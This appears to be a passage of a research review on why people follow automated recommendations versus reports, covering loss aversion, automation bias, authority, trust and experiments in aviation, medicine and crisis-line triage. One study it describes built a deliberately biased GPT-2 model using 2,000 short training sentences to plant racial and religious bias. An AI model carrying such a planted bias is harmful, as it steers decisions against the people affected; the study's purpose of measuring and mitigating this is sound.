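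For example, suppose that releasing someone who offends does 4 units of harm and detaining someone who wouldn't have offended does 1. McLaughlin and Spiess count harm from detention only when it was needless, so without a recommendation the threshold for detention is a 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, chance of offending. Suppose also that losses feel twice as bad as gains feel good.

If the program recommends detention and the judge releases the defendant, he may offend. That would leave her 4 worse off than if she had complied, a loss that feels like 8. If he doesn't offend, she is 1 better off. Release is attractive only if 8*r* is less than 1 − *r*, so the threshold falls to 11%.

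If the program recommends release and the judge detains the defendant anyway, a needless detention feels like a loss of 2 instead of 1, while a justified one is a gain of 4. She detains him only if 4*r* is more than 2(1 − *r*), where *r* is his risk, so the threshold rises to 33%. She will follow the program's recommendation for any defendant whose risk is between 11% and 33%.

As a result, the judge can fail to act on what she knows. Say the program recommends detaining 100 defendants, and she learns at their hearings that 50 of them have a risk of only 15%. She ought to release those 50, but her threshold for detention is now 11%, so she detains all 100. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this kind of distortion can make a recommendation worse than none. The distortion is greatest in hard cases and disappears when the decision-maker is certain of the outcome.

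McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two remedies. When people follow a recommendation too readily, designers can make the program issue it less often. They can also have the program give a neutral answer in borderline cases. Even withholding a risk score can help, because a doctor may read a high score as an instruction to order a test. But the doctor also loses information, so withholding the score improves decisions only when the distortion it removes is worse than that loss. McLaughlin and Spiess derive these results mathematically and do not test them on people.

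Loss aversion and cover from blame would both increase releases after a recommendation to release, so the rise in Kentucky is consistent with either. But if the extra loss is felt privately, it should persist when decisions are anonymous.

### Effort and attention

A directive also saves people the work of choosing what to do. Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on an automated output instead of finding and weighing information themselves. This bias can lead people to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it (an error of omission) or to follow a wrong directive (an error of commission).

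Researchers had usually treated automation bias separately from complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less closely than they should. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of both and argued that attention plays a central part in each. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. On this account, a busy nurse who sees a recommended dose may turn to the next patient without checking the chart, which would have shown that the dose was wrong. She might have questioned the dose if she had compared it with the chart.

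Skipping a check can be sensible. Suppose a wrong recommendation takes ten hours to fix, the program errs once in 50 times, and a check catches half of its errors. Checking saves six minutes on average (600 × 1/50 × 1/2), so a ten-minute check isn't worth it. If the program erred once in 20 times, checking would save 15 minutes and would be worth it. People should therefore check reliable systems less, and doing so is a bias only if they check less than the stakes justify. They are more likely to check too little when someone else would suffer from the error.

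Refusing a directive can also take effort. McLaughlin and Spiess consider an added burden on any departure from a recommendation, right or wrong. A required written justification would be an example. With errors again weighted 4 and 1, and no loss aversion, paperwork weighted 0.5 would lower the judge's threshold from 20% to 10% when the program recommends detention. If the paperwork were weighted above 1, she would detain even a defendant she knew to be harmless. This burden probably matters little in Kentucky, where judges could override a recommendation with a few words over the phone.

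If the effort explanation is right, directives should have the largest effect when people are busy and the choice of action is difficult. The effect should be smaller when checking is quick, or when people have to decide for themselves before they see the directive. McLaughlin and Spiess cite experiments in which people followed advice more if they saw it at the start than if they had already made a provisional judgement. This fits the effort explanation, since advice saves less effort for someone who has already made a judgement, but people who saw the advice first may also have used it as a starting point and adjusted too little from it.

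If people with plenty of time studied the contrary evidence and still followed a wrong directive, that would count against the effort explanation. Eye tracking alone couldn't show that they had studied the evidence, because people can look at a number without taking it in, so an experimenter would also have to ask them what they had read.

### Authority

A person might follow a directive because she thinks the decision is no longer hers. Philosophers distinguish theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to do something. A report relies only on theoretical authority, like a weather forecaster's, while a command relies on practical authority, like an army officer's. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) applies this distinction to governments' use of AI.

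The best-known account of practical authority is the "service conception" of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify a person in subjecting her will to someone else's. His answer has three parts:

- Dependence: an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
- Normal justification: an authority is legitimate if people would probably act on those reasons better by accepting its directives as binding than by trying to follow the reasons themselves.
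- Pre-emption: a directive replaces some of a person's own reasons, instead of joining them as one more thing to weigh.

There is a fairly simple argument for pre-emption. Suppose a doctor would get 80 of 100 yes-or-no treatment decisions right and a program would get 90 right. If she follows the program only when she agrees with it, she will still get 80 right, because she will make the same decisions she would have made without it. To benefit from the program, she must sometimes follow it when she thinks it is wrong.

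The doctor may still have reason to override the program sometimes. Travis Quigley argues that an automatic habit of obeying the state, which people can break when they have reason to, would probably lead to better outcomes than Raz's stricter deference. The same point applies to the doctor. Suppose she is certain that the program is wrong in four cases, and she is right about three of them. If she overrides it in those four and follows it in the rest, she will get 92 decisions right instead of 90. Raz's account allows for some exceptions, because it says that a directive replaces only some of a person's reasons, but the more exceptions it allows, the more a directive looks like very strong advice.

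Other critics deny that better judgement gives anyone authority, an objection Himma puts in the title of an article, *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do*. *The Role of Authority* also argues that being able to play the role of an authority isn't enough to make someone an authority. A diet app might choose healthier meals than its user would, but she wrongs nobody if she ignores its choice and orders chips. I find this objection persuasive against a duty to obey, though she still has a good reason to take the app's advice.

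Raz also requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises Raz's account over this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The condition is hard even for governments to meet, and at least as hard for software, since patients often can't learn how a program weighs the possible harms.

Raz's account is about when people should defer, but explaining their behaviour requires only that they do. A judge might treat a program's directives as binding because the state adopted it, even if the program is poor. If authority explains the effect, we would expect people to stop using their own evidence on the matters a directive covers, even when they have plenty of time and nobody will blame them. We would also expect a weaker effect when an equally accurate directive comes from a source with no standing to give it, so finding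 no difference would count against this explanation. So would finding that people gave their own evidence as much weight after a command as after a suggestion.

### Trust as granted discretion

Philosophers disagree about whether deferring to AI in this way can be a form of trust. In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, Hatherley argues that doctors can rely on AI but cannot trust it, and worries that this reliance could displace their authority over diagnosis and treatment. Other critics say that talk of trusting AI shifts responsibility away from the people who build and deploy it.

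*Trust in medical artificial intelligence* (Nickel, 2022) defends an account of trust that doesn't require the software to have good will. On this account, a doctor trusts a program when she is disposed to let it settle certain questions because she expects that it will settle them well and that it ought to. The second expectation comes from what the program is for. If its makers offer it to predict which patients will return to hospital, she is entitled to expect decent predictions. A doctor who defers only because she has no better option doesn't trust the program in Nickel's sense.

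The program can't owe her anything, so the obligation belongs to the people who designed and deployed it. Nickel says she trusts them through the program, much as someone might trust whoever delivers packages to her building, even if they have never met.

Nickel also asks whether the doctor knows the reasons for granting discretion and whether the discretion has proper limits. If a hospital introduced a program to help patients but secretly used it to compare doctors' performance, the doctor's trust would be unsound even if every prediction were accurate.

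Drawing on Raz, Nickel notes that people can have practical reasons to let something else decide for them, such as a need to coordinate. For example, the collision-avoidance system TCAS coordinates the instructions it gives to the pilots of two aircraft, and a pilot who reconsiders hers on its merits could undo that coordination.

### Telling the explanations apart

An experimenter could give everyone the same prediction, add a directive for half of them, and see how much more often that half takes the recommended action. Changing one feature of the situation at a time would then help to separate the explanations:

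| Change | Belief | Blame | Effort | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People know the exact risk and the consequences | Effect disappears | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Nobody can trace an error to the person | Remains | Effect disappears | Remains | Remains |
| Time is plentiful and checking is easy | Remains | Remains | Effect disappears | Remains |
| An equally accurate source has no official standing | Remains | Effect shrinks | Remains | Effect disappears |

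Each column assumes that only one explanation applies, which is unlikely outside a laboratory. Loss aversion is harder to isolate because its effect could persist under all four changes, although it should not affect people who are certain of the outcome.

Asking people for their own estimate of the risk would also help. If a directive to release a defendant changes a judge's decision by changing her beliefs, her estimate of the risk should change too. If it does so by reducing the blame she expects, she would release the defendant while considering him as dangerous as before.

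Only belief and authority, in Raz's sense, require a person to think that the system is competent. Blame and effort can make someone comply even if they think poorly of the system or have no opinion of it. Effort is a partial exception, because people may stop checking a system because they have become confident in it. Nickel discusses a rival account by Ferrario and colleagues in which relying on a system with little or no monitoring is itself trust. That seems right for a nurse who stops checking a program's doses after hundreds of correct ones, but not for a nurse who never had time to check. If both learn that the program has become less accurate, the first will probably start checking again, while the second will keep accepting its doses until someone gives her more time.

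## Simulator and laboratory experiments with operators

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can both make pilots lose control, but they require nearly opposite responses, and using the wrong one makes the problem worse. If a wing stalls, losing lift because air no longer flows smoothly over it, the pilot should lower the nose and add power. If the tail stalls, the nose drops by itself, and the pilot should pull back on the controls and retract the flaps.

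In a survey of regional airline pilots reported in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), 93% of the 386 who replied said they mainly detected ice by looking for it. But pilots can't see every surface where ice forms, and they may not see the tail. A system that sensed the ice could show them where it was or what to do about it.

### A status display and a command display

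Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared these two kinds of help by randomly assigning 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group had no aid, another had a status display that showed where the ice was, and the third had a command display that showed instructions for responding. In the terms used so far, the status display gave a report and the command display gave a directive.

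Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a simulator that moved and shook as an iced aircraft would. Eight approaches had wing ice, eight had tail ice and four had no ice. Both displays were right 70% of the time. Sarter and Schroeder also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when it began and whether the autopilot was on.

Bragg and colleagues report that pilots facing icing stalled 30% of the time without an aid. Pilots with an aid stalled 18% of the time when it was right and 89% of the time when it was wrong, combining results for the command and status displays. Wrong information did more harm on the command display than on the status display, and more when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

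At 70% reliability, the aids may well have caused more stalls than they prevented. Weighting the stall rates for correct and incorrect aids gives 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%, or about 39%, compared with 30% for pilots with no aid. On these figures, an aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to break even. That estimate is rough because pilots might follow a more reliable aid more readily, which would make each of its errors more harmful. The status display alone may have come closer to breaking even. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) cites research in which aids that only gathered or analysed information improved performance at reliabilities as low as 70%.

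The comparison between right and wrong information is fairly reliable, because each pilot with an aid experienced both and the difference was very large. The comparison between displays is less reliable, because different pilots used each display, with only nine in each group. If each pilot contributes one average score, two groups of nine must differ by about one standard deviation to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Small experiments that find a significant difference tend to overestimate its size, because they would have missed a modest one. The experiment is therefore some evidence that wrong commands are worse than wrong status information, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how much worse.

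Sarter and Schroeder did not rule out command displays, which may be better when a pilot has to respond at once, even if they are sometimes wrong. A status display may be better when there is more time to decide, or when a wrong action would do serious harm. Icing is a hard case because it meets both conditions: a stall is urgent, and the wrong response to it can be fatal.

### Information compared with recommended actions

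Crocoll and Coury (1990) had found a similar pattern in *Status or Recommendation*. Participants in a simulated air-defence task had to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. Some saw an aircraft's status, some saw a recommendation, and some saw both. Both kinds of help were useful when correct, but wrong recommendations hurt performance more than wrong status information did. Perhaps people who saw only the status checked further because they had to choose the action themselves.

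Part of the difference might arise because wrong information can still lead to the right action, whereas a wrong recommendation is always for a wrong action. If a display identifies a hostile bomber as a hostile fighter, for example, the operator should still engage it, so the error does no harm. To compare reports and directives fairly, an experimenter needs errors that would lead to the same wrong action if people believed them. Sarter and Schroeder's experiment comes closer to this, because confusing wing ice with tail ice usually leads to the wrong response.

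Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) also varied reliability in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Their 18 participants chose which friendly unit should attack which enemy target, using either an aid that organised the relevant information or one of three that helped to select the attack. The most automated of these three offered a single choice. The aids were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

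Rovira and colleagues found that at 80% reliability, errors reduced accuracy more when the aid helped to select the attack than when it only organised information. At 60%, errors hurt performance with both kinds of aid. Unreliable information can also mislead people, so its safety advantage over recommendations may depend on how reliable the system is. The researchers advised designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to provide information instead, or tools for inspecting the raw data.

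### Following a directive against the gauges

People may not inspect the raw data even when they can. Skitka's *Automation* (1998), a report for NASA, describes five experiments with university students. In the first, 80 students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and map were always right.

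Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

Even so, the aid helped overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events the aid got right and lost about six on the 12 it got wrong. If students had behaved the same way at every level of reliability, the aid would have stopped helping when its reliability fell to about 80%, close to the rough figure of 83% for icing.

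These totals depend on error rates that the experimenters chose, so they don't predict how much a real system would help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that experiments with simulated aids measure how people respond to what they believe is a system's advice, not how a deployed system performs. Recalculating the totals with a real system's error rate wouldn't solve this, because people are more prone to automation bias when the automation is highly accurate, according to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). An airline pilot whose equipment is wrong once in 10,000 times might therefore be more likely to miss that error than Skitka's students were to miss theirs.

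The students estimated on average that 82% of the aid's directives were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so they do not seem to have trusted it too much. They also knew that the gauges were never wrong. Even a student who trusted the aid greatly would have rejected all six wrong directives by checking the gauges and acting on what they showed.

Trust probably still had some influence. Students who followed more of the wrong directives tended to agree that the aid made them more accurate (a correlation of 0.59) and that it let them off-load responsibility (0.66). Those who thought it gave more wrong directives followed fewer of them (−0.44), although in the text Skitka draws the opposite conclusion from the same table. These figures are imprecise because the analysis included only 39 students, and students who followed the aid may have adjusted their opinions afterwards to match their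 actions.

The aid announced a problem and named a response together, so the experiment can't separate belief in the announcement from obedience to the directive. A student who pressed the wrong button might have done the same if the aid had only reported that a gauge was in its red zone.

In a second experiment, Skitka looked for ways to prevent these errors. She had 144 students work either alone or in pairs, and varied their training. Adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error, and neither did telling students that they must verify every directive or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced the number of wrong directives students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not help them notice events the aid had missed.

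*Check the box!*, a study of automated personnel selection, cites a flight-simulation experiment in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. This result fits the effort explanation fairly well, since people have more reason to check when they must answer for the result. It also limits the blame explanation, because following a directive protects people from blame only if those judging them accept "the computer told me to" as an excuse, and people who must answer for accuracy can't count on that.

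### Recommendations to act and to do nothing

The students who followed wrong directives might have overlooked the gauges, or read them and believed the computer instead. To distinguish these explanations, Skitka gave other students written scenarios in which the computer and the gauges disagreed, along with the stated reliability of each.

In one scenario, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft with a damaged engine. The computer recommended shutting down engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable they split about evenly. They made the same choices whether the nearest airport was close or far away. Some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, but the group as a whole favoured neither.

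In the other scenarios, participants chose between acting and not acting. Skitka asked 61 students to imagine supervising a nuclear reactor. For half, the computer recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed overheating while the computer reported no problem. She scored each choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges showed overheating.

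These scores mean that students sided with the computer in 68% of choices when it called for action but in only 31% when it called for none. They favoured whichever source called for a shutdown. The preference was stronger when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity. In a similar scenario about a car with possible engine trouble, 69 students favoured stopping, but only if the neighbourhood was safe.

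Skitka calls this an action bias, which may be too harsh. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the reactor is overheating before anyone looks at the instruments. The computer, which is right 80% of the time, indicates that it is overheating, and the gauges, which are right 90% of the time, indicate that it isn't. If their errors are independent, the chance of overheating is about 31%. If a missed emergency is nine times as bad as a needless shutdown, shutting down is right whenever the chance of overheating exceeds 10%, so it is right here even though the more reliable source indicates no problem. The students may have been weighing the possible harms, as the treatment rule described earlier requires.

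An explicit instruction may add little if people already know how to respond to a report. In the scenarios, the computer recommended a shutdown, while the gauges only gave readings. Yet students followed the gauges about as often as they followed the computer when each pointed to a shutdown (69% and 68%). This may be because the scenario had told them that their training called for a shutdown when the gauges showed overheating.

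Skitka concluded that students in the simulator had followed wrong directives because they didn't check the gauges. When she showed students both messages, the preference for the computer disappeared. This supports the effort explanation, but reading two sentences on a page is much easier than watching gauges while steering. Later research suggests that checking isn't enough. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes cases in which people accepted wrong output after opening information that would have exposed the error, which it calls "looking-but-not-seeing".

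### Routine performance and performance at failure

If directives save effort but make errors harder to catch, systems that do more of the work should help more when they work correctly and do more harm when they fail. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) looked for this trade-off across 18 experiments. It ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises when a system takes over a later stage of a task, such as selecting an action, or does more of the work within a stage.

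As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people performed worse when the automation failed. They also had less situation awareness, meaning they knew less about what was happening around them and what was likely to happen next. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm seemed most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions, which is roughly the difference between reports and directives.

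That boundary makes sense if having to choose an action keeps people aware of the situation. *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a review of flight-deck automation, mentions a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which an intermediate level of automation made up for the loss of awareness under full automation.

The way Onnasch and colleagues combined the experiments limits what their analysis can show. A meta-analysis often converts each result into a common measure of size, such as the number of standard deviations between two groups, and gives more weight to more precise experiments. Onnasch and colleagues instead summarised the effects by their level of statistical significance. Significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect:

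| Difference between groups | People in each group | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 10 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 100 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,000 | 0.025 |

The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the automation had no effect. By the usual standard of 0.05, only the second and third experiments found a significant difference, although the first found one as large as the second's and much larger than the third's. A summary based on significance can therefore suggest the direction of a change in performance, but not its size. Designers choosing between a command display and a status display need the size to judge whether the gain in normal operation outweighs the loss when the automation fails.

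The boundary between analysis and action selection is also less certain than the overall trend, because the eighteen experiments were spread across several degrees of automation and not all of them measured every outcome. The experiments also used different tasks, so an abrupt change at the boundary could partly reflect which tasks researchers automated to which degree.

Later experiments have had mixed results. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested for the trade-off with licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Experienced operators working in a crew may have ways of keeping track of a plant that students in a laboratory task lack.

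In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (2021), participants controlled a distant robot either by driving it with some assistance or by letting it navigate on its own. As expected, they did better with autonomous navigation in a simple task and with assisted driving in a complex task, where the automation failed more often. Unexpectedly, they were more aware of obstacles in the complex task when the robot navigated, perhaps because driving took up their attention. Automation can free people's attention for monitoring or lead them to monitor less, and which effect is larger seems to depend on the task.

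### How trust changes after an error

Most of these experiments measured what people did, and only some asked what they thought of the system. In *Toward Quantifying Trust Dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2023) asked 75 people to rate their trust in an automated aid after each of 40 trials. Participants first studied a series of images. In each trial, they chose which of two images they had seen before, received a recommendation from the aid, and then gave a final answer.

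Trust fell more after the aid made a mistake than it rose after the aid was right. This response can be reasonable. Suppose someone thinks an aid's accuracy is equally likely to be 90% or 60%, so she expects it to be right 75% of the time. After one correct recommendation, she should raise that estimate to 78%. After one wrong recommendation, she should lower it to 66%. The mistake changes her estimate three times as much because it is more surprising.

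Other changes in trust are harder to defend. A mistake by the aid reduced trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong than when it was right, even though the participant's answer didn't affect the aid's reliability. A correct recommendation also raised trust more when the participant's first answer had been wrong. Here participants may have been judging how useful the aid was to them, which is sensible but differs from judging its accuracy.

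In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) used a mock emergency to test whether people would stop following a robot after it made a mistake. The robot guided each of 26 people to a meeting room, but for half of them it went into the wrong room on the way. A fire alarm then went off, and artificial smoke filled the corridor. All 26 followed the robot when it pointed towards an exit they hadn't used, although they could have left the way they came in.

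The result surprised the researchers because people in their earlier computer-simulated evacuations had often stopped following a robot after it guided them badly. But only 13 people in the physical experiment had seen the robot go wrong. Even if a fifth of all people would refuse to follow such a robot, a group of 13 would include none of them about one time in 18. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that most people would refuse, but it can't show that nearly everyone would comply.

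Following the robot wasn't obviously a mistake, either. People in an unfamiliar building might reasonably assume that an emergency robot knew about a closer exit, and that its poor guidance to a meeting room was little evidence of how it would guide them in a fire. A small follow-up tested over-reliance better by having the robot point to a dark room with no visible way out. Most participants still didn't leave the way they had entered, though some waited beside the robot instead of going into the room.

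The smoke made the situation more urgent than a written scenario, but the participants knew they were in a university study. Some may have suspected that the fire wasn't real, or trusted that no researcher would send them into danger. In that case, they could have been trusting the experimenters rather than the robot, and would have followed it just as readily however badly it had guided them.

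## Experiments with AI advice worded as information or instruction

In the icing simulator, the two displays pilots saw differed in both layout and wording. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports a cleaner comparison, in which the same model output was worded in two ways. The 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts in the study each read eight summaries of calls to an imaginary crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

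### One output, two wordings

When the model favoured calling the police, some participants read a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") and others read a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When it favoured medical help, the recommendation group read advice to call for medical help, while the flag group saw no flag.

Adam and colleagues randomly varied each man's race and religion. They also made two versions of the model from the language model GPT-2. One was much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American or Muslim men, a bias that took only 2,000 short training sentences to create. The other suggested calling the police equally often regardless of race or religion. Each participant who received AI advice saw one model and one wording throughout, and another group had no AI.

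Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts called the police significantly more often for African-American or Muslim men. With recommendations from the biased model, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men. (For example, if they called the police for 30% of white men, they would call for about 40% of African-American men.) The odds were 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary left out. Non-experts' ratios were similar, at 1.55 and 1.72. When the same biased model only flagged calls, all the ratios were between 0.79 and 1.12, and none differed significantly from 1.

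A significant effect with one wording and no significant effect with the other doesn't prove that the wordings' effects differ. Adam and colleagues analysed each group separately and report no test of the difference, but their confidence intervals can be used for a rough one. For clinicians deciding about African-American men, chance could easily explain the gap between the ratios of 1.54 and 1.12 (*p* ≈ 0.25). The evidence of a difference is stronger for Muslim men, with *p* ≈ 0.03 for clinicians and 0.003 for non-experts. For non-experts deciding about African-American men, *p* ≈ 0.07.

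The wordings differ more clearly in how closely people followed the model. The table shows how many times higher the odds of calling the police were when the model suggested it, with the same rough test:

| Participants and model | Recommendation | Flag | Rough *p*-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, biased | 2.82 | 0.87 | 0.0002 |
| Clinicians, unbiased | 2.74 | 1.57 | 0.07 |
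| Non-experts, biased | 3.82 | 0.99 | below 0.0001 |
| Non-experts, unbiased | 2.87 | 1.18 | 0.001 |

Flags therefore had a drawback, because people also followed the unbiased model less. If a clinician would otherwise call the police 30% of the time, an odds ratio of 2.74 raises that to 54%, while an odds ratio of 1.57 raises it to only 40%. Non-experts almost ignored flags from either model. An unbiased model can still be wrong about who is violent, so whether the flags were worth the drawback depends on how often the model was right. Adam and colleagues measured disparities and adherence, not whether decisions were correct.

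Clinicians may have used the flags selectively. They followed recommendations from the two models about equally, but they followed flags only from the unbiased one (1.57 against 0.87, *p* ≈ 0.05 on the same rough test). Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model called for police involvement so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, clinicians given recommendations had the same reason to doubt the model but did not act on it.

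This result is hard to explain by blame, since nobody would hold participants responsible for a wrong answer about an imaginary caller. The belief explanation fits only a little better, because a flag should have given participants nearly as much information as a recommendation. They knew that a risk of violence was the reason to call the police. A recommendation does imply that the risk is high enough to act on, whereas "risk of violence" could describe a 5% chance. The flag group also had to notice that a flag was missing to learn that the model's output supported medical help.

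The finding that people were unbiased on their own is less certain. The summaries stated race outright and mentioned religion in passing, for example by saying that a man didn't drink because he was a practising Muslim. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, accent or photograph might have triggered prejudices that participants suppressed when they saw race in print.

### A single treatment, a shortlist or a warning

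A later experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found that the most direct form of advice led to the best decisions, even though the advice was often poor.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treating it must decide how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The program in the experiment found the 100 past patients most similar to the current one, compared death rates under 12 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, and recommended the one with the lowest rate.

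In a test on the records of 6,928 other patients, the program's recommendations appeared better overall than the original doctors' decisions. This advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases, including patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. This may be because doctors often reduce treatment when a patient is already recovering, which can make light treatment look safer than it is. The program was designed to compare patients who were equally ill, but it lacked some of the information their doctors had.

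Sivaraman and colleagues chose six complex cases and recruited 228 critical care physicians in the United States. They randomly assigned each physician to one form of advice:

- Recommended Treatment, the plan with the lowest estimated risk of death.
- Options to Consider, two or three plans with low estimated risk.
- Options to Avoid, one to three plans with the highest estimated risk.

Each physician treated four to six of the patients and received no advice on one of them. Five sepsis experts had rated each patient's 14 to 16 possible treatments without seeing the program's output. A decision counted as optimal if it was among the treatments with the highest rating for that patient.

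| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The only significant difference between any two rows was that physicians did better with a recommended treatment than with options to avoid. No form of advice differed significantly from no advice. The recommended treatment came closest, with an odds ratio of 1.69, but its *p*-value was 0.077 after correction for the number of comparisons. Sivaraman and colleagues' preregistered analysis, which used the experts' full seven-point ratings, gave a ratio of only 1.22, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.67. However, a supplementary analysis that counted good-enough treatments and adjusted for the quality of the advice found a significant benefit. The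 experiment gives some reason to think the recommendation helped, but doesn't establish it.

More surprisingly, the recommendation did no apparent harm. Physicians who saw it chose optimally far more often than they would have by obeying it, and they would have chosen optimally about 47% of the time if they had ignored it.

### Partly adopting a poor recommendation

Sivaraman and colleagues explain this by what physicians did when they didn't accept the recommendation. The researchers arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other. A treatment was adjacent to the recommended one if it matched on one axis and was one step away on the other. For example, a physician could accept the program's advice on fluids but add a vasopressor.

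When the recommendation was good, the share of physicians who chose an adjacent treatment fell from 48.7% without advice to 21.3% with it. When it was poor, the share rose from 25.5% to 38.8%. This rise alone was not significant (*p* = 0.09), but the contrast between good and poor advice was highly significant. With poor advice, adjacent treatments were far more likely to be optimal than those further away.

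Adapting advice can help even when the advice is wrong. If the best dose of a drug is 4 units, a physician would give 2 on her own, and a program recommends 6, going halfway towards the program gives her exactly the right dose. But if the program recommends 0, going halfway takes her to 1, which is further from the right dose than her original 2. Adapting the advice can help when her dose and the program's are on opposite sides of the right one, or when the advice makes her look at the patient again.

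Seven physicians wrote that the advice led them to think harder about the case, and five of those seven had seen the recommended treatment. One felt as though someone was watching over their shoulder. Those numbers are small, but physicians who saw a single recommendation were also more likely to tick a box saying that the program had made them second-guess their plan.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on an analysis that Sivaraman and colleagues added after collecting the data. It also depends on where the best treatments were on the grid in a handful of cases. When the advice was poor, the best treatment was often one step from the recommended one. If it had been on the far side of the grid, the same small adjustments would have left physicians with the wrong treatment.

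Physicians also did not reliably spot bad advice. When the program recommended a specific treatment, they chose it 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% when they had no advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. When the program shortlisted poor options, the share choosing one of them rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. When it warned against a good treatment, the share choosing that treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

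All three forms of advice were directives, since a list of treatments to avoid still tells a physician what not to do. All three also drew on the same estimates of the risk of death. The screen with the recommended treatment, for instance, called it a plan "you may want to consider" and said that it had the lowest risk among similar patients. The experiment compares one suggestion with several, and positive advice with negative advice, but no group received only the risk estimates, so it can't show whether physicians would have done better with information alone. The forms other than the single recommendation probably caused trouble partly because they were awkward to use. One physician complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence", and 23 said they would rather hear what to do than what not to do.

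### Evidence in place of an answer

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed a more thorough alternative, which he calls evaluative AI. A system would offer evidence for and against each answer the person is considering, instead of recommending one and defending it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes his example of a program for diagnosing skin cancer. The program rules out unlikely conditions, lists several plausible ones, and shows what supports and contradicts each. The doctor chooses which to examine and reaches her own conclusion.

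Miller expects this to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, because people would no longer have to accept or reject a machine's answer. He argues that it also suits how people naturally make decisions, which is by forming a few hypotheses and testing them against what they see. But it takes more effort.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on house prices. They measured evidence by asking how much more common a feature is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

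weight of evidence = log [ P(feature | hypothesis) / P(feature | not hypothesis) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose 40% of low-priced houses and 10% of other houses are in a certain district. Being in that district has a weight of log 4, or about 1.4, in favour of a low price. If a new kitchen is half as common among low-priced houses as among others, it has a weight of log ½, or about −0.7. For a house with both features, the total is 0.7, which doubles the odds of a low price. Someone who initially thought low, medium and high prices equally likely would now put the chance of a low price at 50%. Adding weights assumes that the features are independent within each group of houses, which is rarely quite true.

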